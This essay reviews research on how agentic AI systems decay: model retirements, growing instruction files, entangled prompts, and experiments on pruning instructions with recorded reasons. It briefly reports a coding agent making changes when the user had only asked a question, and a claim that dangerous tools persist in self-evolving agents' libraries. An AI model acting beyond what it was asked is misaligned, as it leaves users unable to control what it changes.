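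He compared each developer's productivity across releases, which matters because a company may assign its best people to the hardest code. He also controlled for the release, length of employment, management duties, and the shares of work on bug fixes, on new files, and in files with complicated individual functions. In his model, a typical developer who worked entirely at the periphery produced 5,359 lines of changes per release, compared with 3,594 for one who worked entirely in the core.

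That is a drop of about a third. When Sturtevant modelled new features and bug fixes separately, output fell by about 43% and 44%, which is closer to his headline figure of 50%. Lines of code are a crude measure of output, because a week of careful thought may end in a one-line repair. Still, the study compared developers with themselves, which makes it stronger evidence than a simple comparison of two teams.

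Complicated individual functions had no significant effect on a developer's total output, but working in the core did. Connections between parts seem to matter more, which is another reason not to judge Linux by the complexity of its average function.

Sturtevant also found that differences of this kind could account for a threefold increase in defect density and a tenfold increase in staff turnover. If Naur was right, the turnover is especially damaging, because the company keeps losing people who understand its most difficult code. But the code could also become tangled because its maintainers keep leaving.

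### Why adding is easier than removing

Maintainers of tangled code often keep parts they no longer need because removing code takes more knowledge than adding it. A programmer can add a rule by finding one place where it works and checking the new case, but to remove a rule, the programmer has to know everything that depends on it, including any customers or other programs that rely on its effects.

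Developers find this kind of knowledge hard to get. In the surveys by LaToza and colleagues, 55% said understanding how their changes affect code elsewhere was a serious problem, and 73% said it takes a lot of effort to tell whether code was a temporary workaround. One developer said they sometimes made a change and relied on testers to find whatever else needed changing.

An invented example shows how the clutter builds up. A wholesaler's billing program dates each invoice on the last day of the month, except customer 4417's, which it dates on the 25th. Anna, a programmer, added this exception in ten minutes because the customer's accounting system rejected invoices dated any later. The customer has since replaced that system, and Anna has left the company. The next maintainer can see what the exception does, but not why it is there.

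Suppose the maintainer has three options:

| Option | Likely cost to the maintainer's company |
| --- | --- |
| Leave the exception alone | 10 minutes of extra reading a year, or under 2 hours over ten years |
| Find out why it exists | 6 hours of searching and asking around |
| Delete it without checking | A 1 in 20 chance of causing 200 hours of work, or 10 hours on average |

Leaving the exception in place takes the least effort, even though it no longer does anything useful. Every later maintainer faces the same choice and will probably leave it too. With 300 such exceptions, the company loses 50 hours a year just to reading them. The exceptions can also interact. If each of ten exceptions may or may not apply to the same invoice, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and a programmer who adds a new discount may have to consider many of those combinations.

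If Anna had left the comment "remove when customer 4417 replaces its accounting system", the maintainer could have found out whether the exception was still needed with a ten-minute phone call. A test would have been less helpful. A test that checks for the 25th would protect the exception while the customer needs it, but it would also fail when somebody rightly deletes it. Unless the test includes the reason for the exception, the next maintainer may take that failure as proof that the exception is still needed.

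## Which causes of software decay also act on agentic systems?

Ordinary software decays because the world around it changes, users keep asking for features, people forget the reasons for old decisions, and parts become so entangled that changing one affects others. All four causes also act on agentic systems. Changes in the environment and entanglement affect agentic systems more than ordinary code. Feature requests affect both about equally, and forgetting the reasons for old decisions probably does somewhat more damage to agentic systems. Unlike most ordinary programs, agentic systems also behave differently from run to run and can write parts of themselves.

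### A changing world and a rented model

Like other software, an agentic system contains assumptions about file formats and business rules, which go out of date as Lehman described. It also contains assumptions about how its model behaves. Many teams rent that model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and can't use it after the shutdown date the company sets. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep the old version.

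Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-hosting site GitHub for commits (recorded changes) that moved an application off a retired model. An estimated 82% of these migrations came after the shutdown date. The length of notice seems to matter a lot. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, and 89% of migrations from its models were late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service retired with a full year's notice. Kim's coders classed only 40% of the late migrations as repairs to a product in use, so a late migration does not always mean that a product had broken. Some failures were hard to notice. In one application, the error-handling code hid the failed calls, so a breed-identification feature always returned "Golden Retriever".

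Replacing the model also causes problems. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared three OpenAI models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, by giving each one 900 benchmark questions 50 times. They counted a newer model as reliably worse on a question only if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. On all three benchmarks, every upgrade led to reliably better results on some questions and reliably worse results on others. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, for example, the average instruction-following score rose by 1.9 points, but GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions.

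Xu and Wu tested single questions rather than agent tasks, and they chose benchmarks on which the models gave inconsistent answers, so routine work would probably show fewer changes. In their tests, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small differences in format. Such differences matter particularly for agents, because harness code that expects an exact format may fail where a person would hardly notice a change. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single measure that predicts which cases an update will break, so teams can't easily tell in advance where to look.

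*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a product that assists call-centre staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month. Forced migrations to a new model come roughly every 12 months. A prompt written for the old model may put a new one at a disadvantage, so the team has to choose the model and adapt the prompt at the same time.

A model may also change without getting a new name. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the host may have silently changed the model, but ordinary run-to-run variation could explain a single failure just as well.

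Ordinary programs also depend on outside services that change, but they seldom depend on one that determines what they do next. Changes in outside services therefore affect agents more strongly.

### Pressure for features, and for corrections

Users ask for new features in agents as they do in other programs. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) intercepted the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. For the four open-source agents, they traced changes in the instructions and tool definitions to 496 units of work, mostly pull requests (sets of changes proposed together). Of the 444 units with a stated reason, 29% were for a new capability.

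An older study, *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern in 1,262 changed prompts from 243 software projects. About 30% of the edits added a component, such as an instruction or an example, and only 9% removed one. A language model classed about 60% of the commits that changed prompts as feature work, but this figure is rough because the method's best reported accuracy was 51%.

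The most common reason in the newer study was the model's behaviour, appearing in 34% of the units. For example, Gemini CLI's developers changed its instructions because the agent sometimes made changes when a user had only asked a question. Programmers can often fix an ordinary bug by correcting the faulty line, but developers can't edit a rented model, so the easiest fix is to add a sentence to the prompt. Demand for features is about the same as in ordinary software, but the need to correct the model's behaviour gives developers an extra reason to add text.

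### Lost reasons

Developers often fail to record why they changed a prompt. Tafreshipour and colleagues found that only 21.9% of 931 commit messages mentioned the prompt change, and most of those said little more than "Tweak prompts". In the newer study by Paixão and colleagues, developers explained the change to the instructions or tool definitions in 48% of the units. In another 42%, they explained only the accompanying code change, and in the rest they gave no reason. Paixão and colleagues also read review discussions and linked issues, so their higher figure doesn't show that habits have improved.

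Forgetting why something was written probably does more harm with prompts than with code, though there is no good evidence that developers forget more often with prompts. Anyone who reads a billing program can see that it dates one customer's invoices on the 25th, even without knowing why. But they can't tell what an instruction in a prompt does just by reading it, because its effect depends on the model. For example, Claude Code's instructions once told the model not to add comments to code unless the user asked. A developer can't tell from that sentence which mistakes prompted it, or whether a newer model would still make them. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) attributes the growth of instruction files to this loss of reasons.

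### Every instruction can interfere with every other

Engineers noticed that learned systems are prone to entanglement well before they built today's agents. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) warned that such systems are quick to build but often very expensive to maintain. One reason is entanglement, which they summarized as the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything." For example, a model that predicts which advertisement a person will click combines many input signals, and adding, removing or altering one signal may change the importance of all the others.

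A programmer can hide data inside a module so that the rest of the program can't access it, but instructions in a model's context have no such boundary. The model receives all of them on every call, so any one may affect how it follows any other. A set of n instructions contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 39 instructions make 741 pairs, and a fortieth adds 39 more.

Most pairs of rules are harmless, since a rule about file names will rarely affect a rule about politeness. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) divided Claude Code's system prompt into 56 blocks, which form 1,540 pairs. Simple filters left 100 to 200 pairs worth checking. Mason found 21 cases of interference, of which 13 were rules repeated in slightly different words and four were direct contradictions. For example, one rule was to "ALWAYS" use the to-do list tool, but another was never to use it when committing code. Mason labelled these cases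 without a second reader and did not test whether they changed what the agent did.

Contradictions also seem rare in any one edit. Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed 15 inconsistencies among their 1,262 changed prompts. One prompt asked for chapters that were "not short" and later added "Keep it short!" However, a language model did the first screening and may have missed some inconsistencies.

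A compiler rejects some inconsistent code, but a model given conflicting instructions simply follows one or the other. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave conflicting instructions to 14 open-weight models and scored about 1.9 million replies. The first of two conflicting lines won 72% to 95% of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. A policy at the start of the system message lost most conflicts with later lines in every Qwen model, but won most of those on which gpt-oss acted. Replacing the model can therefore change which of two old instructions an agent follows, even if nobody has edited either.

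Developers can restore some boundaries by putting instructions into skills that load only when they are used. But a lot of text still reaches the model by default. Paixão and colleagues found that Claude Code's description of a single tool, for running workflows with several agents, was 19,290 characters long. The harness sent it even though their test prompt had nothing to do with workflows.

### From machine-learning debt to agentic technical debt

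Sculley and colleagues described two other patterns that writers on agents have taken up. A correction cascade starts when engineers have a model for one problem and need to solve a slightly different one. They train a second model to correct the output of the first, and perhaps a third to correct the second. Improving one model can then make the whole system worse. A pipeline jungle is data-preparation code that has grown into a tangle of steps and intermediate files as engineers added data sources one at a time.

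Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026) adapt both in *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems*. They define agentic technical debt as the liability that builds up when teams patch together prompts, memory, tools and control rules faster than they can validate and govern them. In their "prompt cascade", a team adds "be polite", then "do not promise refunds", then "respond in JSON", until nobody can safely edit the prompt. They recommend moving some of these rules into ordinary code, where a check either passes or fails.

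Their "orchestration jungle" comes from an insurance workflow that one of them observed, in which separate agents for car, home and life policies worked one after another. Each agent added a delay and another possible point of failure, and a change to one could require rechecking the whole chain.

Hydari and colleagues list five mechanisms through which the debt accumulates:

- **Autonomy:** the agent chooses its own tools and steps, which may not match what the user intended.
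- **Semantic ambiguity:** small changes in wording can change behaviour.
- **Stochasticity:** identical inputs can lead to different plans and tool calls.
- **Persistent state:** stored memory can become stale or inconsistent.
- **Latency amplification:** poor model calls cost seconds and can set off retries.

Latency looks more like an operating problem than a cause of decay, since a system can be slow from its first day. The other four could plausibly make a system harder to change as it grows. Hydari and colleagues distinguish the debt from a "stochastic tax", the recurring cost of keeping an agent's behaviour acceptable. They give definitions and examples, but no figures on how common the debt is.

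Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) cover more ground in *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* but don't add measurements. They started with 31 kinds of debt they had found in an earlier review of the literature on AI systems, and worked out what each would look like in an agentic system. For instance, glue code, which connects separate software packages, becomes fragile code for coordinating agents, and leftover debugging code becomes leftover debugging prompts. Several of the researchers reviewed the pairings and discussed the doubtful ones until they agreed.

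Tukur and colleagues' mapping is conceptual, although the paper calls it an "empirical contribution". They did not examine working agentic systems to see which of the 31 debts were present. Their method also matched every old debt with exactly one agentic counterpart, so it could not have shown that any old debt had disappeared.

### Identical inputs, different actions

A conventional program usually does the same thing when given the same input, so programmers can reproduce its faults. An agent given the same input may choose a different tool each time. The result of each step goes into the next prompt, so a small early difference can lead to quite different actions later.

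Because of this variation, a team needs many runs to find out whether a part is still needed. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of tasks with an instruction and 80% without it. The team needs about 200 runs with the instruction and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing each of 39 instructions this way takes 8,000 runs, 200 with the full set and 200 with each instruction removed. Those runs still wouldn't show what happens when the team removes two instructions together.

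Large effects are much easier to detect. If success fell from 90% to 50%, about 20 runs on each side would be enough. But a single run is unreliable. Xu and Wu cite earlier work on small open-weight models in which comparing one answer per question missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not.

Sculley and colleagues recommended regularly testing a system with one input signal left out at a time, to find signals it no longer needs. The same method works for an agent's instructions, but it requires many runs, which gives teams a reason to put it off.

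### Do self-built tool libraries only ever grow?

Agents can write their own memory, skills and tools, so a system may grow even when no developer is working on it. The blogger leehanchung's essay *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* describes a harness of about 600 lines for controlling a web browser. When the agent needs to upload a file and has no function for it, it writes one into the harness's helper file. Each function added this way makes the file longer, though the essay presents this as an example of a shrinking harness, and it saves developers from writing every function in advance.

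*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) claims that once a dangerous tool enters an agent's library and proves useful, it persists through all later generations of the agent. The paper calls this "capability monotonicity" and describes it as a ratchet, but asserts it as a general property without measuring how long tools survive.

Self-built libraries don't have to work this way. *Self-Evolving Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Tool-Augmented Spatial Reasoning* (2026) describes a library that removes a skill if either of these conditions holds:

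- the agent has used it a minimum number of times, and its error rate > w × the error limit
- the time since its last use > w × the idle limit

The factor w starts at 1 and rises towards a fixed ceiling as a skill ages, so older skills get more protection. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) presents a maintenance program that merges duplicate skills, repairs faulty ones and retires those that are obsolete or keep failing.

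These are research systems, so they show that a library can shrink but not that most do. Part of the claim also still holds, because a rule based on errors and disuse will not remove a harmful tool that works well and that the agent keeps using.

Growth matters because the agent has to find the right tool. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) proves that this gets harder under simple assumptions. Suppose a search program scores every tool for relevance and picks the highest. Let f(s) be the probability density of the right tool's score, and G(s) the chance that an irrelevant tool scores below s. If the library holds N tools and the irrelevant ones score independently, then:

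probability of picking the right tool = ∫ f(s) × G(s)^(N−1) ds

Each extra tool multiplies the expression inside the integral by another G(s), which is below 1 wherever the two kinds of score overlap, so the probability falls. If each irrelevant tool has a 0.5% chance of outscoring the right one, the search succeeds about 95% of the time with 10 irrelevant tools and 61% with 100. The proof assumes a fixed search method, but developers can improve the method.

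Performance began to drop at different library sizes in different experiments. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, reports a test in which the agent chose correctly 96% to 98% of the time with 16 to 32 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. Grouping the skills into a hierarchy delayed the drop. In *Skill-Use* (2026), performance fell when the library grew from one skill to ten and then changed little up to 30. In most of the failures with larger libraries, the model used no skill at all. A library of a few dozen skills therefore needn't get steadily worse as it grows, but one with hundreds probably needs better search or regular pruning.

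Pruning and repair may bring only modest gains. Song and colleagues' maintenance program raised the success rate of agents that search for skills by 0.7 to 2.9 percentage points on a benchmark of simulated household tasks. They tested it with GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the gain could differ with a current one.

### Cheap text and replaceable parts

Agentic systems have an advantage over ordinary software because developers can easily rewrite their instruction text. Across the releases that Paixão and colleagues compared, the five agents' developers added 306,176 characters of instructions and removed 263,685, or about 86 for every 100 added. This suggests that they weren't afraid to change existing text. The first request of one agent, OpenCode, shrank by almost a quarter between its earliest and latest releases.

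Developers can also make large changes to an agentic system very quickly. One release of Claude Code replaced 18 tool definitions with a single tool for finding the others, cutting the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. The next release restored the definitions a day later. The reason is unknown because Claude Code's development records are private. Few teams could remove and restore so much of an ordinary program in a day. Easier rewriting doesn't reduce the work of testing, however, and a team that rewrites a prompt without knowing the reasons behind it may bring back old failures.

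Developers can also replace some components entirely, including the model, which does most of the difficult work. Kim found that moving to a new model added a median of 6 lines in applications that only send prompts. The median was 63 lines in applications with agents or tools, and more than 200 in the smaller set that Kim's coders had checked by hand. Even that is a small change for replacing such an important component. Lehman's maintainers had no comparable way to improve a program by changing a few hundred lines.

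The parts that remain still have to fit the new model. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends treating an upgrade as a migration of the agent's memory, by testing the new model on the old notes and completely rebuilding the indexes used to search them. Of the model migrations with a named destination, only 8% went to a different provider.

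## Do the instructions given to agents grow without being pruned?

Developers can easily keep an agent's instructions short because plain English is easy to edit. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, August 2026) checked whether they do by following the instruction files of 1,867 public GitHub repositories through their version histories. The study counted each separate command as one instruction and used a matching program to recognise instructions after small changes in wording. This allowed it to record when each of 247,694 instructions was added and when, if ever, it was removed.

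On average, a file's instruction count rose by 226% over its recorded life. Excluding wholesale rewrites, files gained a net 4.7 instructions per commit. The median file ended with 39 instructions, and one file in ten ended with 131 or more.

The median file ended with only about 19% more instructions than it started with, so a minority of fast-growing files must have produced most of the 226% average increase. About 64% of repositories gained instructions and 27% lost them. Growth also slowed. The average increase had reached 103% after a quarter of a file's life and 206% after three-quarters, but the last quarter added only 16 percentage points.

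Developers removed about half of the 247,694 instructions before the end of the record, mostly in bulk. Ordinary edits deleted 40,355, or 16% of the total. Rewrites deleted another 84,233 and account for 67.2% of all removals. The study defines a rewrite as a commit that removes at least three-quarters of a file with five or more instructions. The typical rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12, and almost a third of rewrites left the file empty. Developers said in 5% of the commit messages that the file had grown too long, and none said that it had stopped working.

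Files grew again after rewrites. In 52 files with a long enough record, the median instruction count rose by 2.8% per commit before the first rewrite, fell by 73.1% in the rewrite, and then rose by 4.8% per commit. The later percentage is higher, but it applies to much smaller files. For every 100 instructions they held just before the rewrite, the files gained about two per commit before it and a little over one afterwards. Rewrites shrank files for at least a while, and the median file was still 61% below its old size ten commits later. But files that survived long enough to be measured again kept growing, adding an average of 37 instructions in the stretch after a first rewrite, compared with 35 in the stretch before it.

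### How forgetting could produce steady growth

Chakrabarti attributes the growth to developers' reluctance to delete instructions once the reasons for them have been lost. Only 0.9% of the instructions contained a phrase such as "because" or "so that".

The model starts from the deletion hazard, the chance that a developer removes an instruction at the next change to its file, given that it is still there. A developer who deletes with care needs two things: the original reason, and confirmation that the instruction is excess, meaning that the agent would do just as well without it. If *a* is the instruction's age in commits, then:

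h(a) = ρ(a) × s(a)

Here ρ(a) is the chance that somebody can still recover the reason, and s(a) is the chance that the instruction is excess. The model assumes geometric forgetting, in which each commit wipes out the same fraction of the remaining knowledge:

ρ(a) = e^(−b × a)

The fitted forgetting rate *b* is 0.222, so about 80% of existing knowledge remains after each commit, and half is lost after ln 2 ÷ 0.222 = 3.1 commits. The fitted *s* is 0.072, which means about 7% of instructions would be removed at each commit if everyone remembered everything.

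An instruction reaches age *a* only if it escapes deletion at every earlier step, so its chance of survival is a product:

S(a) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(a))

With the fitted values, the numbers work out as follows.

| Age in commits | Reason still recoverable | Chance of deletion at this commit | Instructions still in the file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 5.8% | 94% |
| 3 | 51% | 3.7% | 87% |
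| 5 | 33% | 2.4% | 82% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.8% | 77% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.1% | 75% |

The last column stops falling because the hazard shrinks so quickly. It settles at S∞ = 74.5%, the share of instructions that nobody ever deletes in an ordinary edit. If developers add *A* instructions per commit, the expected size of the file after *t* commits is then:

size ≈ A × S∞ × t + a constant

Suppose developers add 6.3 instructions per commit. Deletions rise at first and then level off at about 1.6 per commit, which leaves a net gain of 6.3 × 0.745 = 4.7. A file that starts empty has about 240 instructions after 50 commits and about 475 after 100. (The 6.3 is chosen to reproduce the observed net growth, so the match is no evidence for the model.)

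The model predicts endless growth only if the hazard falls all the way to zero. If developers kept even a 0.5% chance per commit of deleting any instruction, however old, the file would eventually stop growing, though only at more than 900 instructions. Few files would last long enough for that to matter. The bigger limitation is that the model covers only the periods between rewrites, and rewrites remove twice as many instructions as ordinary edits do.

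### What it takes to prove an instruction useless

A developer who no longer knows the reason for an instruction could remove it to test whether the agent still needs it. But this test can mislead when two instructions have the same effect. For example, a file might contain the lines "Run the tests before committing" and "Never commit code that fails a test". The agent still runs the tests if the developer removes either line, so both look unnecessary, but it may stop testing if the developer removes both.

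A developer would have to try every combination of instructions to be certain of finding the smallest set that works. A file with *n* instructions has 2^n combinations, or about 550 billion for the median file's 39. But someone who remembers that two lines date from the same broken release can delete one of them immediately.

This contrast is somewhat overdrawn, because few developers need the smallest possible set. They can remove instructions one at a time, test the agent after each deletion, and keep the deletion if nothing gets worse. Once the first line about running tests is gone, deleting the second causes a failure that the test can detect. The whole process takes 39 tests, or about 8,000 runs, which is a lot of work but feasible. It would still not reveal the need for instructions that guard against rare events.

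### Could something else explain the pattern?

The main field evidence for forgetting is that older instructions have a lower deletion hazard. Chakrabarti compared this with what four other explanations predict.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the records show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions go out of date | Hazard rises with age | Hazard falls |
| Projects move on to other concerns | Hazard rises with age | Hazard falls |
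| Badly written instructions die early and sturdy ones remain | A particular slowing curve | The curve fits worse than geometric decay |
| Developers spread a fixed effort over a growing file | Deletions stay flat as the file grows | Deletions rise by about two-thirds when a file doubles |

The last explanation may be partly right, since deletions did not quite keep pace with file size. But the hazard still fell with age after the study controlled for file size.

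The third explanation is harder to dismiss. Developers may remove bad instructions early, and those that remain may be worth keeping. In the model's terms, *s* would fall with age and memory would matter little. The records show only the product of *ρ* and *s*, so we can't tell from them which of the two is falling. The shape of the curve clearly favours forgetting under the study's main method, where geometric decay scored 0.82 out of 1 and the rival scored below zero. Under a second method the scores were much closer, at 0.66 and 0.54.

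Two further findings weakly support forgetting as an explanation. Developers deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, perhaps because they remember the reasons for their own instructions longer, but they may simply feel freer to delete their own text. Files in which at least one instruction gave a reason had a third fewer rewrites than comparable files, though careful teams might both write down reasons and keep tidier files.

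### An experiment with comments

The cause can't be determined from field records, so Chakrabarti ran an experiment in which only some maintainers could leave notes. It used IFEval, a benchmark of writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as using no commas. Chakrabarti hid the requirements and gave the maintainer only a general description of the task.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, played both roles. In each round, one copy wrote an answer under the current instructions. The program checked two randomly chosen requirements and reported failures vaguely, for example saying that the word count was off. A fresh copy with no memory of earlier rounds then added or deleted instructions. In the comment condition, this second copy also attached a note to each change, giving the failure that led to it, a guess at the hidden requirement, the guesses already ruled out and what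 would prove the new guess wrong. The program removed these notes before the copy writing the answer read the instructions.

After 51 rounds on 184 tasks, the maintainers without comments had an average of 6.6 instructions, and those with comments had 2.2. The benchmark's own instructions also averaged 2.2. The excess was 211.3% without comments and 1.4% with them. The shorter prompts worked as well as the longer ones, with both groups meeting 44.0% of the requirements. Neither group did well compared with the benchmark's own instructions, which met 85.6%.

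A shorter, 15-round run separated the effect of reasons from the effect of having any comments. It measured excess against the smallest set of instructions that had passed a check.

| What the maintainer could read | Excess instructions |
| --- | --- |
| No comments | 56.0% |
| Nothing, although it wrote comments | 35.9% |
| Comments from unrelated tasks | −0.2% |
| Its own task's comments | 12.7% |

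Unrelated comments shortened the prompts even more than real ones did, but the resulting prompts met 5.1 percentage points fewer requirements. A prompt can be short because too little was added to it. Only the real comments made prompts much shorter without making them worse.

Almost all of the benefit disappeared when the maintainer wrote the reasons in its notes as free text instead of in a structured format. Chakrabarti had tried five other formats before settling on the structured one. A team that asks people to "add a comment saying why" should probably not expect the headline result.

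Stronger models accumulated more instructions. With no comments, and with the same small model writing the answers, the excess after 15 rounds was 68% for Haiku 4.5, 207% for Sonnet 5 and 572% for Opus 5. Stronger models may identify more possible causes for a vague complaint and add an instruction for each. Comments cut Opus 5's excess by 351 percentage points, to about 220%. Opus 5 met slightly more requirements than Haiku 4.5 (45.3% against 40.9%), so some of its additions may have been useful. This comparison used 64 tasks and a single run of each.

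These tasks were very small, each with two or three hidden requirements that never changed. A real file has dozens of instructions, some of which matter only a few times a year. Even in these tasks, instructions didn't always accumulate. On a set of coding conventions, maintainers without comments ended only 1.7% above the reference after six rounds.

Chakrabarti also tried the method on 11 real instruction files that developers later rewrote. A model reconstructed the reasons from each project's history, and another model pruned the old file with or without those reasons. Two judge models then scored how often an agent's work obeyed the instructions the developers had kept.

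| Version of the file | Average instructions | Instructions obeyed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the developers' rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the developers' rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by a model without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

Comments again gave the best result. More surprisingly, after the developers' rewrites removed three-quarters of the text, the agent followed the remaining instructions slightly less often. If clutter were the main reason agents fail to follow instructions, the agent should have followed them more often. With 11 files, the difference could be noise.

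### What other studies find

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) also found more adding than removing in the 2,303 instruction files they examined for *Agent READMEs*, though their sample overlaps with Chakrabarti's, who took the list of repositories from them. The median change to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while developers deleted a median of fewer than 15 words for every type of file. In 100 changes the researchers labelled by hand, developers added instructions in 66, reworded them in 32 and deleted them in 19.

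In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) counted the section headings that developers added to and removed from 448 files, using the same large collection of projects that use coding agents. Developers added more headings than they removed in all 16 categories of content, with 4,297 additions and 1,099 deletions overall. Some of the additions may be headings that were in the files when they were first created.

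They also found clutter that doesn't show up in counts of a single file. Among popular repositories with any instruction file, 42% kept files in two or more formats for different agents. When two such files covered the same topic, their guidance differed 16% of the time. In Dawarich, a location-history app, one file includes an instruction to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier, while the other requires Biome.

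Many instruction files hardly change, and steady growth occurs mainly in the files that people actively work on. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues, 2026) started from 10,000 mature, popular repositories and found 155 AGENTS.md files. Half had never changed since their creation, although the format was only months old. In the ten files with the most edits, developers added instructions in 78 changes and removed them in 23. Shanto and colleagues likewise found only one recorded change for 40% of the files they studied.

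Skills grow much less than instruction files that apply to every task. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and last versions of 2,608 skills that developers had revised. About 60% ended longer and 24% shorter, but the median gain was only 18 words, and the skills averaged more than 900 words. Developers had revised only 40% of the skills in the sample. A skill covers one kind of task, so it probably attracts fewer unrelated additions.

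Instructions can also move out of one file without being deleted. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) reports daily word counts for a personal repository that three agent tools edited for six weeks. The owner's policy was to turn every repeatable mistake into a rule or an automatic check. The total rule text grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. On day 14, the owner capped the size of the main file, which lost almost half its words within the day, but the rules moved into skills and the total kept growing. A manual clean-up on day 20 cut the total by 32%, but by day 41 it had grown by another 27%.

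Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then replayed five old mistakes on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with and without the fixes. The agent finished four of the tasks, and in three of them the mistake did not occur even without the fix. Only one of those three tested a written rule, which told the agent to check the newest log entry before quoting a decision. The agent checked it in all six runs, three with the rule and three without. Three runs per condition are too few to show that a rule is useless, but testing was cheap. The 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. At that price, the 8,000 runs for a median file would cost around $950.

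Companies that make coding agents remove far more from their own built-in instructions, about 86 characters for every 100 they add. In the releases that Paixão and colleagues compared, the built-in text still grew in four of the five agents, from 1.4-fold in Gemini CLI to 7.8-fold in Codex. So frequent removal slows growth but doesn't necessarily stop it. Pruning can also be automated where a program can score the results. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly alters and prunes coding rules, and its rules made the generated code shorter without breaking it.

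### Do instruction files help?

Excess instructions would matter less if the files helped agents a lot, but the two best-known experiments seem to disagree on whether they do. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) found that the files raised costs without clearly improving results. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents* (Lulla, Zhang et al., 2026) found that agents worked faster with them.

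| | Gloaguen and colleagues | Lulla and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 138 from 12 Python projects with developers' own files, and 300 from popular projects without them | 124 small changes from 10 projects |
| Agents | Claude Code, Codex with two models, Qwen Code | Codex |
| Correct solutions | 2.4 points more with developers' files, 0.5 to 2 points fewer with model-written ones, none statistically significant | No measurement |
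| Resources | Cost up by over 20% on average, with more steps | Median time down 28.6%, median output tokens down 16.6%, median total tokens about the same |

The results conflict less than the headline findings suggest. Lulla and colleagues limited their tasks to changes of at most 100 lines in at most five files, and chose instruction files that described the project's structure and conventions, conditions in which a description should save the most searching. They checked 50 outputs for a real attempt by the agent, but did not check whether the code was correct. Gloaguen and colleagues saw agents run more tests and read more files when they had instructions, which costs money and might or might not be worth it. An agent that finishes sooner may have found the right file faster or may have tested less. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) adds that the earlier work on efficiency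 did not control how the text reached the agent.

Agents do follow the instructions in the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. A benchmark that measures only whether the bug is fixed doesn't count whether agents follow such instructions, even if the developers care about it.

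A single rule can have a large effect when a task calls for it. Wang and colleagues took rules that developers had added to skills and wrote requests that needed them. Across 16 open-weight models, an average of 25% of answers followed the added rule when the model had the old version of the skill, and 66% did when it had the new one. When agents carried out whole tasks, blind judges found that the new version raised the share of correct results by about 10 percentage points. Deleting a rule lowered compliance by 27 to 33 points. Even deleting a duplicate lowered it by 12 points, so developers have some reason to hesitate before pruning.

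### How many instructions can a model follow?

Laboratory tests reviewed in *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) show that models follow a smaller share of their instructions as they are given more. In IFScale, a 2025 test, models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when given all 500. In a 2026 test by Eliav, five models had to obey between 10 and 160 rules. Once there were 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one.

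The second result is less bad than it sounds, because answers that follow every rule become rare as rules are added, even if the model seldom breaks any one of them. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all of 10 rules in 60% of its answers, all of 39 in 14%, and all of 80 in under 2%.

Kutomanov's own test used the simplest instruction available, replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could follow 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when the text consisted entirely of words to replace. The first figure is close to the median file's 39 instructions only by coincidence, because real instructions vary so much in difficulty. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o always obeyed a single instruction to use no commas, but wrote the exact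 number of characters requested in only 62% of cases. Newer models can presumably handle more instructions.

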